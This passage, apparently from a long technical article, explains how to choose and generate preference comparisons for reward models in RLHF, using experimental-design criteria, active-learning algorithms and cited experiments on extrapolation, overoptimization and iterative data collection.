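1. With probability (1 − 1/N)^T, the sample misses the unusual prompt.
2. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), which makes each label correct with probability 1 − 1/N. Both the sample and the labels then turn out this way with probability at least 1 − 2T/N.
3. The most probable weights of length at most α are now (α, 0). Nothing in the data supports a second weight, so the fit spends the whole permitted length on the first.
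4. On the ordinary prompts the model predicts a lead of α for the better response, which is the right order. On the unusual prompt it predicts a lead of −α/2, which is wrong by α.

With a million prompts and 10,000 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time. The better response to the unusual prompt wins all but one in a million comparisons, but the model predicts that it loses all but one in a million. A single label for that prompt would almost certainly correct the model.

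This result assumes far fewer labels than prompts, since otherwise the developer could label every prompt. It also measures the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all million prompts, the loss is only about 0.00001, even though the reward scale in the construction grows with the number of prompts. The result matters most when a rare kind of prompt has high stakes or becomes common after deployment. The four-response problem is more worrying for ordinary training, because training can make a rare response common but doesn't change which prompts the policy receives.

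### When the current policy writes the comparisons

Labeling responses from the current policy can also produce the wrong pairs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies VPO, an existing method that draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy and favors responses whose advantage over a baseline is uncertain. In the paper's example, one response has a true reward of 1 and two others have 0.

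If the first comparison misses the best response, VPO keeps sampling the other two because their rewards relative to the best one are uncertain. But comparing those two with each other doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a unit below the optimum for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest reward the model allows and β is the weight of the KL penalty. When r_max/β is 20, that is more than 240 million rounds.

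Comparing every response with a fixed reference can also fail. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference is so weak that the policy's response nearly always wins, which makes the labels almost uninformative. Including a new response in a pair is therefore not enough to make the comparison informative.

### Slow progress, no progress and enough progress

More data of a given kind may make the estimate along a poorly identified direction accurate enough within the budget, improve it too slowly to matter, or never improve it. In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) formalize the last two cases for a learner that can sample only from an accessible set of inputs but must make predictions elsewhere. They split the remaining variance of a prediction into a reducible part, which shrinks as samples accumulate, and an irreducible part, which would remain even if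 the learner knew the true function everywhere in the accessible set.

In a linear reward model, the irreducible part of the risk comes from whatever portion of the policy's feature difference cannot be built by adding and scaling the feature differences in the available comparisons. Near-duplicate responses are a common cause. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that if the candidate responses to a prompt have nearly identical features, some directions stay unlearnable however many labels a developer buys.

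Their simulations also show how little ordinary sampling can achieve. The starting policy strongly favored a few responses, and in one of the two settings the true rewards were also close together. Choosing pairs in proportion to how often the starting policy would write them gave poor results that hardly improved with more labels. Choosing uniformly from all candidate pairs worked better, but still needed more labels than a design based on the information matrix. The simulations were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so they demonstrate the mechanism but do not show how large its effect is in real systems.

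In an experiment with larger models, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices simulated by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. When all the responses came from the starting policy, the model kept improving as labels accumulated, but slowly. It needed more than 200,000 labels to match what another method achieved with fewer than 20,000. That method kept updating the policy and labeled the pairs whose outcomes were most uncertain. Extrapolating from these results, they expect a million labels collected this way to match a billion of the ordinary kind, but a billion is 5,000 times more than they tested. The two methods also updated the policy differently, so better coverage explains only part of the gap.

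### Checking a purchase before paying for labels

A developer can tell the three cases apart in advance because the information matrix depends on each pair's feature difference z and win probability p, but not on its label. *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2015) uses this property in a two-step method. The first step is to label a small random sample and get a rough estimate of the parameters. The second is to use that estimate to choose all the remaining examples in a single round. No method with more rounds achieves a better convergence rate.

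For a reward model, the quantity to predict is the variance of the error in the policy's estimated gain,

V = mᵀ I⁻¹ m,

where m is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, and I is the current information matrix including the ridge. The check has four steps.

1. Generate unlabeled pairs in exactly the way the purchase would produce them, and compute z and the fitted probability p̂ for each.
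2. Average p̂(1 − p̂) z zᵀ over these pairs. The result, J, is the information expected from one label.
3. For a budget of k labels, compute V(k) = mᵀ (I + kJ)⁻¹ m.
4. Repeat this for budgets 10, 100 and 1,000 times as large.

If √V(k) becomes small compared with the policy's predicted gain within the actual budget, the planned comparisons are enough for this policy. If it becomes small only at larger budgets, the data helps too slowly. If V(k) levels off well above zero, no amount of this kind of data will solve the problem. The table shows this check for a policy that moves one unit along the second feature of the two-feature example, where the standard error of the gain is currently 2.

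| Planned comparisons (all near ties) | Standard error after 10,000 more | After 100,000 more | After 1,000,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary only in the first feature | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Typically differ by 0.01 in the second feature, as in the data | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Typically differ by 0.1 in the second feature | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With a budget of 10,000 labels and a predicted gain of 1, only the third purchase is worth making. The same calculation works for the error on individual responses if the trace of Σ_policy (I + kJ)⁻¹ replaces V(k). Han and colleagues support this kind of measure for direct preference optimization by proving that, with enough data, the policy's loss lies between two constant multiples of a similar trace divided by the number of labels. The lower bound holds on average for any method of estimating the policy from the same comparisons.

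The sample of unlabeled pairs must be large. If it contains fewer pairs than there are features, J has directions with no information only because the sample is small, and the check may wrongly predict that the data will never help. With 4,096 features, a developer should generate several times that many pairs, which takes computing time but no labels. Varying the ridge also helps. If V(k) levels off at a value that changes in inverse proportion to the ridge, the policy uses some direction that neither the old data nor the new contains any information about.

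Errors in the fitted probabilities can also make the check inaccurate. If the current model gives the second feature a weight of 0 but the true weight is 2, the check predicts a standard error of 0.2 from 100 pairs that differ by one unit in that feature alone, while the actual standard error is 0.31. Labeling a small part of the batch first and recomputing J guards against this. The variance formula is also a large-sample approximation, so it can be unreliable when there are very few informative labels. The guarantee in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* holds only above a minimum sample size, which depends on how little information the data provides about the direction it identifies least well. The single label in the four-response problem is far below any such minimum.

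A prediction that more data will not help is more reliable than a prediction that it will. Using only the last layer underestimates the uncertainty, so if the estimate stays high even with the new data, the data is not worth buying. A predicted improvement may fail to appear for reasons the matrix does not capture, such as biased labelers or missing features. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that several earlier selection methods, some designed to minimize uncertainty, produced worse preference data than random sampling. It attributes this partly to noisy labels on ambiguous pairs and got better results from pairs with a large difference in quality.

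The check also has to be repeated after retraining, because m changes with the policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a reward model by retraining it with responses that showed the exploits a policy had found. The retrained model had similar accuracy on the test set, but a new policy still exploited it, mostly in different ways. The experiment shows why low variance for one policy is weak evidence about the next, though it does not establish that poor identification caused the new exploits.

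### When ordinary data is enough

Ordinary comparisons work well when the policy's responses differ from the references in the same ways as the compared responses differ from each other. The expected squared error is then the same as on held-out pairs, and no direction needs special attention. With 4,096 features, cutting the typical error in a reward gap from 0.4 to 0.1 means increasing the number of ordinary comparisons from 100,000 to about 1.6 million.

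The match need not be exact. If the variance of the policy's responses is at most four times that of the data along every direction, four times as many ordinary comparisons are enough to keep the error at the level a perfect match would give. That may be cheaper than finding or generating special pairs. At a ratio of 10,000, as for a one-unit difference in the second feature, buying enough ordinary comparisons is unrealistic.

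Mild optimization, such as picking the best of a few responses from the starting policy, is more likely to meet this condition. If the data also came from the starting policy, and the variance ratios show that the selected responses still resemble the data, a developer can reasonably spend the whole labeling budget on ordinary pairs.

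## How to choose which comparisons to label

When training will move the policy well beyond the responses in the data, the developer needs labels that provide information about reward in the directions the policy will move. There are usually many more unlabeled pairs than the budget can cover, so the developer has to choose among them. Rules from the statistical theory of experimental design can rank pairs before anyone labels them, because the information a pair provides does not depend on its label. But the rules are designed for different goals and can favor very different pairs.

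### What each criterion minimizes

Each standard criterion reduces the covariance matrix of the fitted weights, I⁻¹, to one number and selects the set of pairs that minimizes that number.

- D-optimality minimizes the determinant of I⁻¹, and with it the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible weights.
- A-optimality minimizes the trace of I⁻¹, and with it the average variance of the weights.
- E-optimality minimizes the largest eigenvalue of I⁻¹, which is the variance in the worst-identified direction of length 1.
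- G-optimality minimizes the largest prediction variance, zᵀI⁻¹z, over a chosen set of feature differences.
- c-optimality minimizes the variance of a single prediction, mᵀI⁻¹m, where m could be the average shift that training gives the policy's responses.

The trace of Σ_policy I⁻¹ measures the expected squared error on a policy's responses. Minimizing it is a version of A-optimality that weights each direction by how much those responses vary along it.

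### Dividing 1,000 labels between two directions

Suppose a developer can buy 1,000 labels, all for near ties. Some pairs in the pool differ by 1 unit in a strong direction, others by 0.1 units in a weak direction, and none in both. If a share w of the labels goes to the strong direction, the information is 1,000 × 0.25 × w = 250w in that direction and 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.1² × (1 − w) = 2.5(1 − w) in the weak one. The variances of the two weights are therefore 0.004/w and 0.4/(1 − w).

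| Criterion | Labels for the weak direction | Variance, strong weight | Variance, weak weight | Variance of the gain from a policy shift of (1, 1) | Variance of the gain from a shift of (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, G over the pool, and c for a shift of (1, 0.1) | 50% | 0.008 | 0.8 | 0.808 | 0.016 |
| A, and c for a shift of (1, 1) | 91% | 0.044 | 0.44 | 0.484 | 0.048 |
| E | 99% | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.808 | 0.408 |

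D-optimality splits the labels equally because it minimizes the product of the two variances, and halving either variance reduces that product by the same factor. E-optimality minimizes the larger variance, so it gives labels to the weak direction until both variances are equal. If the policy shifts by (1, 1), the two criteria do equally badly, because D gives the weak direction too few labels and E gives it too many. If the policy shifts by (1, 0.1), E leaves a variance about 25 times the lowest possible, because it puts nearly all the labels on a direction in which the policy barely moves.

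When each pair varies in only one direction and all pairs are near ties, the c-optimal split gives each direction labels in proportion to the size of the policy's shift along it, divided by the size of the available differences. For a shift of (1, 1) and available differences of 1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1 to 10, so the weak direction gets 91% of the labels.

The choice of units also matters. If the developer measures the weak feature in units a tenth as large, its differences become 1, and the A- and E-optimal designs both change to an equal split. The D-, G- and c-optimal designs stay the same. Because the features of reward models have no natural scale, this dependence on units is a good reason to distrust E-optimality for them.

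A c-optimal design requires a forecast of the shift. If the policy is expected to move only in the strong direction, the design puts every label there and leaves the weak weight unidentified, which is a serious problem if the forecast is wrong. A developer can hedge by splitting the labels evenly between the c-optimal and D-optimal designs. Each half provides half the information of its full design, so the variance for any shift is at most twice what either full design would give. In the example, this split gives a variance of 0.58 for the shift of (1, 1), not far above the minimum of 0.484.

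### Designs for extrapolation

Predicting the reward of responses unlike any in the pool is like predicting a curve outside the range where it can be measured. Hoel and Levine (1964) studied where to take measurements for that purpose in *Optimal Spacing and Weighting in Polynomial Prediction*.

Suppose we can measure a straight line only between −1 and 1, with noise of variance σ², and want to predict its height at 3. With n measurements spread evenly over the range, the variance of the prediction is 28σ²/n. Putting half of them at each end lowers it to 10σ²/n. The best design puts two thirds at 1 and one third at −1, for a variance of 9σ²/n. The height at 3 equals twice the height at 1 minus the height at −1, so an error at 1 counts double, and the best design takes twice as many measurements there.

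Most of the gain comes from measuring at the extremes instead of in the middle. For a reward model, this means labeling the pairs that differ most along the policy's shift, as long as the outcome of the comparison remains uncertain. A pool of mostly small differences has the same problem as measurements crowded around zero.

The best design for fitting a straight line measures only at −1 and 1, so it cannot detect curvature. Adding any multiple of x² − 1 changes nothing at those two points but changes the height at 3 by eight times that multiple. Allowing for a quadratic curve requires a third measuring point at 0, and raises the lowest possible variance of the prediction at 3 from 9σ²/n to 289σ²/n. Similarly, a single weight on compliments, fitted to data on zero and one compliments, gives a precise prediction for five compliments that is wrong if people tire of flattery. Some labels at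 intermediate points are therefore worth collecting, even though the linear theory assigns them no value.

### Adding one pair at a time

With thousands of features and millions of candidate pairs, finding the best set exactly is impractical. Most methods instead add the pair that helps most, update the matrix and repeat. If s is again the standard error of a pair's reward gap, labeling the pair multiplies the determinant of I by

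1 + p(1 − p)s².

Greedy D-optimality therefore picks the pair with the largest p(1 − p)s². For c-optimality, the quantity of interest is how much the label lowers mᵀI⁻¹m, which is

p(1 − p)(mᵀI⁻¹z)² / (1 + p(1 − p)s²).

In the allocation example, s² is 0.008 for both kinds of pair after 500 labels in each direction, so greedy D-optimality ranks them equally. But for a policy shift of (1, 1), one more label in the weak direction lowers the variance 100 times as much as one more in the strong direction.

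### Algorithms for a pool of unlabeled pairs

Das and colleagues proved that sampling prompts uniformly can fail, and they proposed Active Preference Optimization (APO) as the remedy. The theoretical version of APO works as follows.

1. Fit the weights to all the labels collected so far.
2. For each prompt, find the two responses whose reward gap has the largest standard error s.
3. Choose the prompt where this value is highest, and have a labeler compare its two responses.
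4. Add the pair to the information matrix and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Average the fitted weights from all rounds, and choose the response with the highest resulting score for each prompt.

The loss on the worst prompt then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T for T labels. APO ranks candidates by s alone, without the factor p(1 − p), so a pair with an almost certain outcome can rank first. The practical version also leaves p(1 − p) out of the matrix, and it picks a whole batch of the most uncertain pairs before updating. If the pool contains ten near-copies of one unusual pair, all ten can enter the same batch, even though the first few labels would have removed most of the uncertainty.

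Shen and colleagues apply D-optimality to the last-layer features and keep the factor p(1 − p). Checking every possible batch would take too long, so they use an approximation. They start from the information matrix M of all the candidates together and calculate how much its determinant depends on each pair, which amounts to ranking the pairs by p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z. A pair scores highly if it differs from the other candidates in an unusual way. A second version adds the information from earlier labels to M, so it also favors directions the existing data covers poorly.

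They also tried pairing responses to different prompts. Five hundred prompts with ten responses each yield 22,500 pairs within prompts but millions across them, so near ties with large feature differences become much easier to find. Part of the information in each cross-prompt label is wasted on reward offsets between prompts, which cannot affect the choice among answers to one prompt. Even so, comparisons across prompts made learning more efficient in most of the tests. Entropy sampling, which picks the pairs with predicted win rates closest to 50%, improved the most. However, existing reward models supplied all the labels, and people may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a good recipe and a good poem.

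*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing all the pairs before collecting any labels, which suits teams that send data to labelers in one large order. The method has four steps.

1. Give every candidate pair the same weight.
2. Find the pair whose reward gap these weights would estimate least precisely, and shift some weight to it.
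3. Repeat until the largest variance is close to its theoretical minimum.
4. Collect labels for each pair in proportion to its weight, and fit the reward model once.

The method ignores differences in p(1 − p), which are unknown in advance. It relies on the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, which states that the D-optimal design is then also G-optimal over the candidate pairs. For n near ties and d features, the largest variance is 4d/n, which is 0.008 for both kinds of pair in the allocation example. The theorem also guarantees an optimal design with at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct pairs.

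Scheid and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst prompt is at most d/√T, up to logarithmic factors and a constant, and that no method can improve on this rate in general. The result is of limited use for real reward models. The proof requires at least d² labels, or about 17 million for 4,096 features, and the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 18,000. The guarantee also covers only responses in the pool. In the example, the policy shift of (1, 1) has a variance of 0.808, about 100 times the largest variance within the pool.

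Labelers also differ in reliability, so Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the labeler together with the pair. They multiply the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by β, the labeler's reliability on the topic. One label then carries information β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where p also depends on β. Their algorithm computes the determinant for every combination of pair and labeler, queries the combination with the largest determinant, and refits the weights.

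A less reliable labeler can be more informative than a more reliable one. For a pair with a reward gap of 1, the factor β²p(1 − p) is 0.20 at a reliability of 1, 0.44 at 2.4 and 0.17 at 5. A labeler who almost never errs picks the better response whether it is slightly or much better, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. If the labeler errs occasionally, the frequency of mistakes shows how large the gap is. For near ties, higher reliability makes the labels more informative.

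All these methods treat the features as fixed while they choose pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tracks uncertainty in more of the network. Its algorithm trains a network on a small labeled set and records how the parameters move during training. It keeps the few directions that account for most of this movement and maintains a normal distribution over positions along them. To choose a query, it samples many reward models from the distribution and looks for the pair whose label would provide the most information about which model is right. After each label, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements.

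The method scores each query by its expected information gain, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the sampled models' predictions. A pair scores highly when confident models disagree about it, and a true tie scores zero if every model predicts 50%. When s is small, the gain is approximately ½p(1 − p)s², so the method ranks pairs similarly to greedy D-optimality.

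Restricting the uncertainty to a few directions has a serious drawback for extrapolation. Plain gradient descent leaves unidentified weights at their starting values, so the recorded movements omit any direction that the first labels give no information about, and the method treats the weight along that direction as known exactly. The paper also tries random directions, which avoid this bias but may still miss the directions that the policy uses.

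### Whether near ties deserve the labels

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to choosing labels to reduce variance. They argue that the sign of the reward gap matters, not its size, because the sign determines which response is ranked higher. Suppose one gap is between 2 and 6 with high confidence, and another is between −0.1 and 0.2. Narrowing the first range is pointless because the sign is already known, whereas the sign of the second gap is still uncertain. The usual criteria would favor labeling the first comparison because its range is wider.

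The simpler algorithm scores each pair by the half-width of its confidence interval minus the absolute value of its estimated gap. The score is positive only if the interval includes zero. In each round, the algorithm selects the pair with the highest score for labeling.

A second algorithm works in rounds and comes with a guarantee. It starts from a G-optimal sample, then designs each round for the pairs whose gaps still have unclear signs, dropping a pair once its estimated gap is clearly above or below zero. At the end it collects fresh labels for all the pairs it selected, because the confidence intervals are valid only if earlier labels did not influence the selection. Standard errors from the other adaptive methods have the same limitation.

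Zhao and Jun's greedy rule can use far fewer labels than a rule that equalizes the variances. In their example, each of d pairs informs a separate weight, and one weight has a small value ε while the others equal 1. Equalizing the variances gives every weight as many labels as the hardest one needs, so the total grows with d/ε². The greedy rule stops labeling the easy pairs early, so its total grows with d + 1/ε². For 100 weights and an ε of 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

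The argument does not support choosing near ties in general. In one of the simulations with 15 features, 40 of the 100 pairs had small gaps and varied mostly along one shared direction. Picking the pairs closest to a predicted tie used most of the labels on those 40 pairs and left few for the other directions. This method determined far fewer signs than any other, including random selection.

For extrapolation, even the refined version targets the wrong signs. Suppose that, with the pool from the allocation example, the true weights are 1 in the strong direction and 2 in the weak one, and the policy can move one unit along either direction but not both. About 20 labels in the strong direction and 400 in the weak one put each estimated weight about two standard errors above zero. The sign of every pair in the pool is then clear, so the sign criterion is met. But the better move depends on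 which weight is larger. The estimated difference has a standard error of 1.1 around a true value of 1, so the policy makes the worse move in 19% of datasets.

The sign criterion also uses the most labels on the smallest gaps, where a wrong sign matters least. Determining the sign of a gap of 0.001 by direct comparison takes about 16 million labels, and a mistake loses 0.001 units of reward. A practical version would need a threshold below which the developer accepts either sign.

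The objection is strongest for best-of-n sampling with small n, where the policy chooses among responses much like those in the pool. Part of it also applies to policy training. If the estimated gain from a planned shift is 1 with a standard error of 0.1, more labels about that shift are unlikely to change what the developer does. In policy training, labels are best used to settle the signs of the gains from shifts the policy might make, rather than the signs of the reward gaps between responses in the pool.

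### Choosing queries by their effect on the policy

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) built a method on this idea in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. The method finds several policies that could each be the best given the labels so far, and takes the two whose difference in expected reward is most uncertain. It then chooses the question whose answer should reveal the most about this difference. If the reward is linear in the features and the uncertainty is normally distributed, this is greedy c-optimality, with m as the difference between the two policies' average features. The method collects no labels along a direction in which the candidate policies have the same average features, however poorly identified that direction is.

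Hübotter and colleagues' transductive active learning uses the same principle to select samples for a given set of target predictions. Zhao and Jun describe a related criterion, XY-optimality, for finding the single best option. It divides the uncertainty about the difference between two options by the estimated size of that difference, so it focuses on options that are hard to tell apart.

Training several candidate language models for every batch of labels would take a lot of compute. With less compute, the developer can draw several plausible sets of weights from the last-layer covariance and use each set to pick the best of many responses from the current policy. The differences between the selections show which directions affect the choice. This method doesn't cover behavior that the current policy never produces, so the developer has to repeat it as training proceeds.

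### What the experiments measured

A selection method can improve accuracy on ordinary pairs without reducing extrapolation risk, so it matters what each experiment measured.

| Experiment | Labels | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, movie reviews | APO: 10% of 5,000 pairs; random: 40% | Policies trained with PPO | APO won 60:40 |
| Das and colleagues, dialogue | 2,000 of 8,000 pairs | Policies trained with PPO | APO won 60:40 against random |
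| Shen and colleagues, dialogue | Batches of 125 to 1,000 | Rank correlation, best of 500 | The two D-optimal versions were the best and most stable of eight methods |
| Zhao and Jun, dialogue | Batches of 50 | Accuracy, best of 8 | The greedy sign rule beat five alternatives, some by margins within the error |
| Liu and colleagues, rated conversations | 5,000 of about 34,000 pairs | Accuracy, best of 2 to 4 | Choosing pairs and labelers beat random; choosing pairs alone did not |
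| *Subspace Inference*, simulated control tasks | One query at a time | Preference prediction, policies trained on fixed data | Policies were competitive with those from other Bayesian methods |

Only Das and colleagues trained language model policies on the resulting reward models. On movie reviews, 5% of the labels, chosen by APO, gave higher accuracy than 40% chosen at random. But sentiment is an unusually simple quality, and a classifier supplied the labels without noise. For the dialogue test, the researchers filled more than half of the training pool with pairs whose rewards differed by less than 1, because they expected random selection to do badly there. The 60:40 wins show that better selection can improve the trained policy, but not whether the gain came from better coverage of the policy's new responses or from higher accuracy overall.

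The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the most sobering, and its human ratings make it more realistic than most. Using the PRISM dataset, they trained the last layer on features from a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and let each reward model choose among two to four responses that people had scored. With batches of 50 labels, the chosen responses had these average human scores:

| What the method chose | Average human score |
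|---|---|
| Pairs and labelers, D-optimal | 69.7 |
| Labelers only, D-optimal | 69.3 |
| Nothing (random pairs and labelers) | 68.7 |
| Pairs only, D-optimal | 68.4 |
| Pairs only, APO | 66.2 |

Choosing labelers helped, but choosing pairs alone did not, and APO did clearly worse than random selection. Further tests on nine public sets of comparisons gave similar results. Random selection was more accurate than D-optimal selection of pairs on five of the nine sets with batches of 50, and on all nine with batches of 100. Random selection also did better than APO on every set with both batch sizes. The combined method had an advantage because its label count leaves out the existing labels it needs to estimate each labeler's reliability.

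In the same team's simulation with five features, choosing pairs deliberately did help. After 1,000 labels, the average length of the error in the weights was 3.3 for random selection, 2.0 for APO, 1.5 for D-optimal pairs and 1.25 for choosing pairs and labelers together. But the estimates were still not good. The true weight vector has a length of 1.12, so setting every weight to zero would have given a slightly smaller average error than the best method.

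### Why random selection can look just as good

The PRISM test had 3,072 features and 5,000 labels, or fewer than two labels per feature. Early in such a run, the information matrix consists mostly of the ridge, and the fitted win probabilities are little better than guesses. Near-duplicates within batches could also explain why larger batches gave worse results. Shen and colleagues found that their D-optimal rules worked better with smaller batches. No one has tested either explanation directly on PRISM.

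The test sets are another reason, which applies even when selection works perfectly. Suppose a pool has 100,000 near-tied pairs, of which 99% differ by 1 unit in a common feature and 1% differ by 1 unit in a rare one. The developer again buys 1,000 labels.

| | Random selection | D-optimal selection |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the common and the rare feature | 990 and 10 | 500 and 500 |
| Variance, common feature | 0.004 | 0.008 |
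| Variance, rare feature | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| Mean squared error on pairs like those in the pool | 0.008 | 0.008 |

D-optimal selection lowers the variance for the rare feature to a fiftieth of what it is under random selection. The aggregate error is the same under both, because random selection divides the labels in proportion to how often each feature matters in the test. A study that measures only accuracy on similar pairs could therefore show no benefit from D-optimal selection, even though it would make a policy that moves along the rare feature much safer.

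If D-optimal selection only matches random selection on ordinary pairs, that is therefore weak evidence against it. A better test would be to train a policy on each reward model, optimize both policies to the same distance from the starting policy, and measure how far the learned reward exceeds the true one. The win rates from Das and colleagues come closest to this test, but they don't separate errors in the reward from other differences between the two policies.

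### When informative pairs expose a wrong model

Selection also depends on the reward model having the right form. Biologists have argued about a similar problem in models of chemical signaling inside cells. These models are often "sloppy", meaning that most directions in their parameters are poorly identified. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, concluded that modelers should focus on predictions rather than parameters.

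Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) reported in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design* that no single experiment could determine all the parameters of a simulated signaling network, but five complementary experiments together could. Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011) disputed the paper's conclusions in a published comment. The corresponding choice for reward models is whether to label comparisons that help determine all the weights, as under D- and E-optimality, or only the prediction that the policy needs, as under c-optimality.

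White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) later warned in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that mechanisms left out of the model can become important in complementary experiments. In their examples, the carefully chosen data determined the parameters precisely, but the model could no longer fit all the data and so predicted less well than before.

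The most informative pairs for a reward model are unusual by construction, and a linear reward on fixed features is most likely to be wrong on unusual pairs. Selection can choose many pairs that contain the same few garbled responses with extreme features, and the labels on those pairs can pull the weights away from values that work on normal text. Noisy labels on ambiguous pairs are a related problem, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* cites them as part of the explanation for poor results from selection.

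A developer can guard against this by reading a sample of the selected pairs before paying for labels and by reserving part of the budget for random pairs. Reserving a fifth raises the variance of any target by at most a quarter, because the other four fifths still follow the design. If a model fitted to all the labels predicts the random pairs clearly worse than a model fitted to the random pairs alone, the selected pairs have revealed a fault in the features or the form of the reward. Labeling more selected pairs would then reduce the variance of the weights without correcting their error.

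## How to produce comparisons that the existing pool lacks

A selection rule can only choose which pairs in the pool to label. If no pair varies along a direction v, no selection can reduce the uncertainty in the reward model's weight along v. If the pairs vary only a little along v, even the best selection adds limited information, because k labels add at most a quarter of the sum of the k largest values of (v·z)² in the pool.

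In the flattery example, 10,000 comparisons provided only 5 units of information about the flattery weight. If no unlabeled pair in the pool differs by more than 0.2 units of flattery, the best 1,000 pairs would add at most 10 units of information. For a policy that has become 3 units more flattering, the standard error of the predicted gain would still be at least 0.77. A thousand pairs that differ by a full unit could reduce it to about 0.19.

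This check needs no labels. The developer computes v·z for every pair, compares the largest values with the policy's shift along v, and reads the pairs that produce them, since garbled text often causes the extremes. The direction v should come from the policy's actual shift rather than from a named attribute such as length, because a pool may contain large differences in length and thoroughness together but none in length alone. The developer should also try re-pairing existing responses before generating new ones. If the pool contains terse and long responses but never compares them, pairing them supplies the missing difference.

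### Sampling from the current policy in rounds

The policy itself is the most direct source of missing pairs. A round of collection has four steps.

1. Train a policy against the current reward model and sample its responses to fresh prompts.
2. Pair each response with one from another source, such as the starting policy or an earlier checkpoint.
3. Have people label the pairs, and add them to all the earlier comparisons.
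4. Refit the reward model, train the policy again and repeat.

Collecting new comparisons in rounds was already common practice when Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) analyzed it theoretically in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They report that Anthropic and Meta ran such rounds about once a week. Meta's Llama 2 project started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added 1.4 million of its own.

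The choice of the second response affects how much information each label carries. Pairing the current policy's responses with the starting policy's captures traits that all the current policy's responses share, but the outcome may then be almost certain, as with Li and Yan's weak reference. Suppose the current policy's responses score 5 units of reward higher than the starting policy's. Replacing the starting policy with a checkpoint halfway between them halves the feature difference, which reduces the information per label, but it also halves the reward gap, which makes the outcome less certain. Overall, each label carries about 2.6 times as much information. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic paired responses from models at different stages of training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature.

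Their own proposal is a second policy, the "enhancer", chosen so that the reward difference between its responses and the main policy's is as uncertain as possible. The enhancer may move away from the main policy only while the uncertainty it explores outweighs the KL penalty. Li and Yan instead direct the queries at the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. They prove that the resulting loss grows only polynomially in all the parameters of the model, which no earlier method of this kind had achieved.

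Xiong and colleagues tested a simpler version that used the starting policy as the second source. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels instead of people, and each method used about 77,000 of them.

| Method | Source of training pairs | True reward, familiar prompts | True reward, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | 77,000 pairs collected in advance | 2.15 | 1.71 |
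| Multi-step rejection sampling | The same pairs, plus new responses labeled by a learned reward model | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Three rounds of collection | 25,000 pairs collected in advance, 52,000 during training | 2.67 | 2.46 |

The rounds clearly beat training on a fixed dataset. But the second method nearly matched them without any new labels from the stand-in, so fresh labels may explain only a small part of the improvement. In a 2024 follow-up, Ye and colleagues also ran three rounds, with the best of four responses as the second source. The final policy won 78% of comparisons against one trained on fixed data. The preference model that supplied the labels also judged those comparisons, but the policy's win rate also rose from 9.4% to 17.7% on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4.

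*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested more directly whether repeated rounds of RLHF prevent overoptimization. The experiments ran for four rounds with 1,000 prompts each, using small models and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the labeler. In the first round, the policy's true reward turned negative beyond a KL of about 200. When the policy was restarted from its original state each round, the fourth-round policies kept a positive true reward beyond that KL. But some overoptimization remained, and the gains faded after the third round.

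Wolf and colleagues got the best results by fitting the reward model to the data from all rounds. When they used a sample from all rounds that was no larger than a single round's data, the result was only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Much of the benefit of pooling may therefore come from having more data.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer an explanation for why repeated rounds of collecting comparisons from the current policy help even without deliberate exploration. A good enough first batch moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch covers the best policy's responses better and makes the next update more accurate. They prove that the error can shrink by a constant factor per round. By contrast, a learner restricted to the starting policy's responses needs a number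 of labels proportional to C/ε² to reach an error of ε, where C is a worst-case version of the variance ratio between the best policy and the data.

The fast phase cannot last, because a noisy label carries limited information however good the coverage is. The theorem also requires each batch, including the first, to exceed a threshold that grows with C, which can be enormous if the starting policy almost never writes the responses that matter. Rounds therefore speed up learning much less along directions the early policy never explores than along those it explores a little.

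A round has failed to supply the missing pairs if v·z is still small in the new batch, or if one side wins nearly every comparison.

### Editing one attribute of a response

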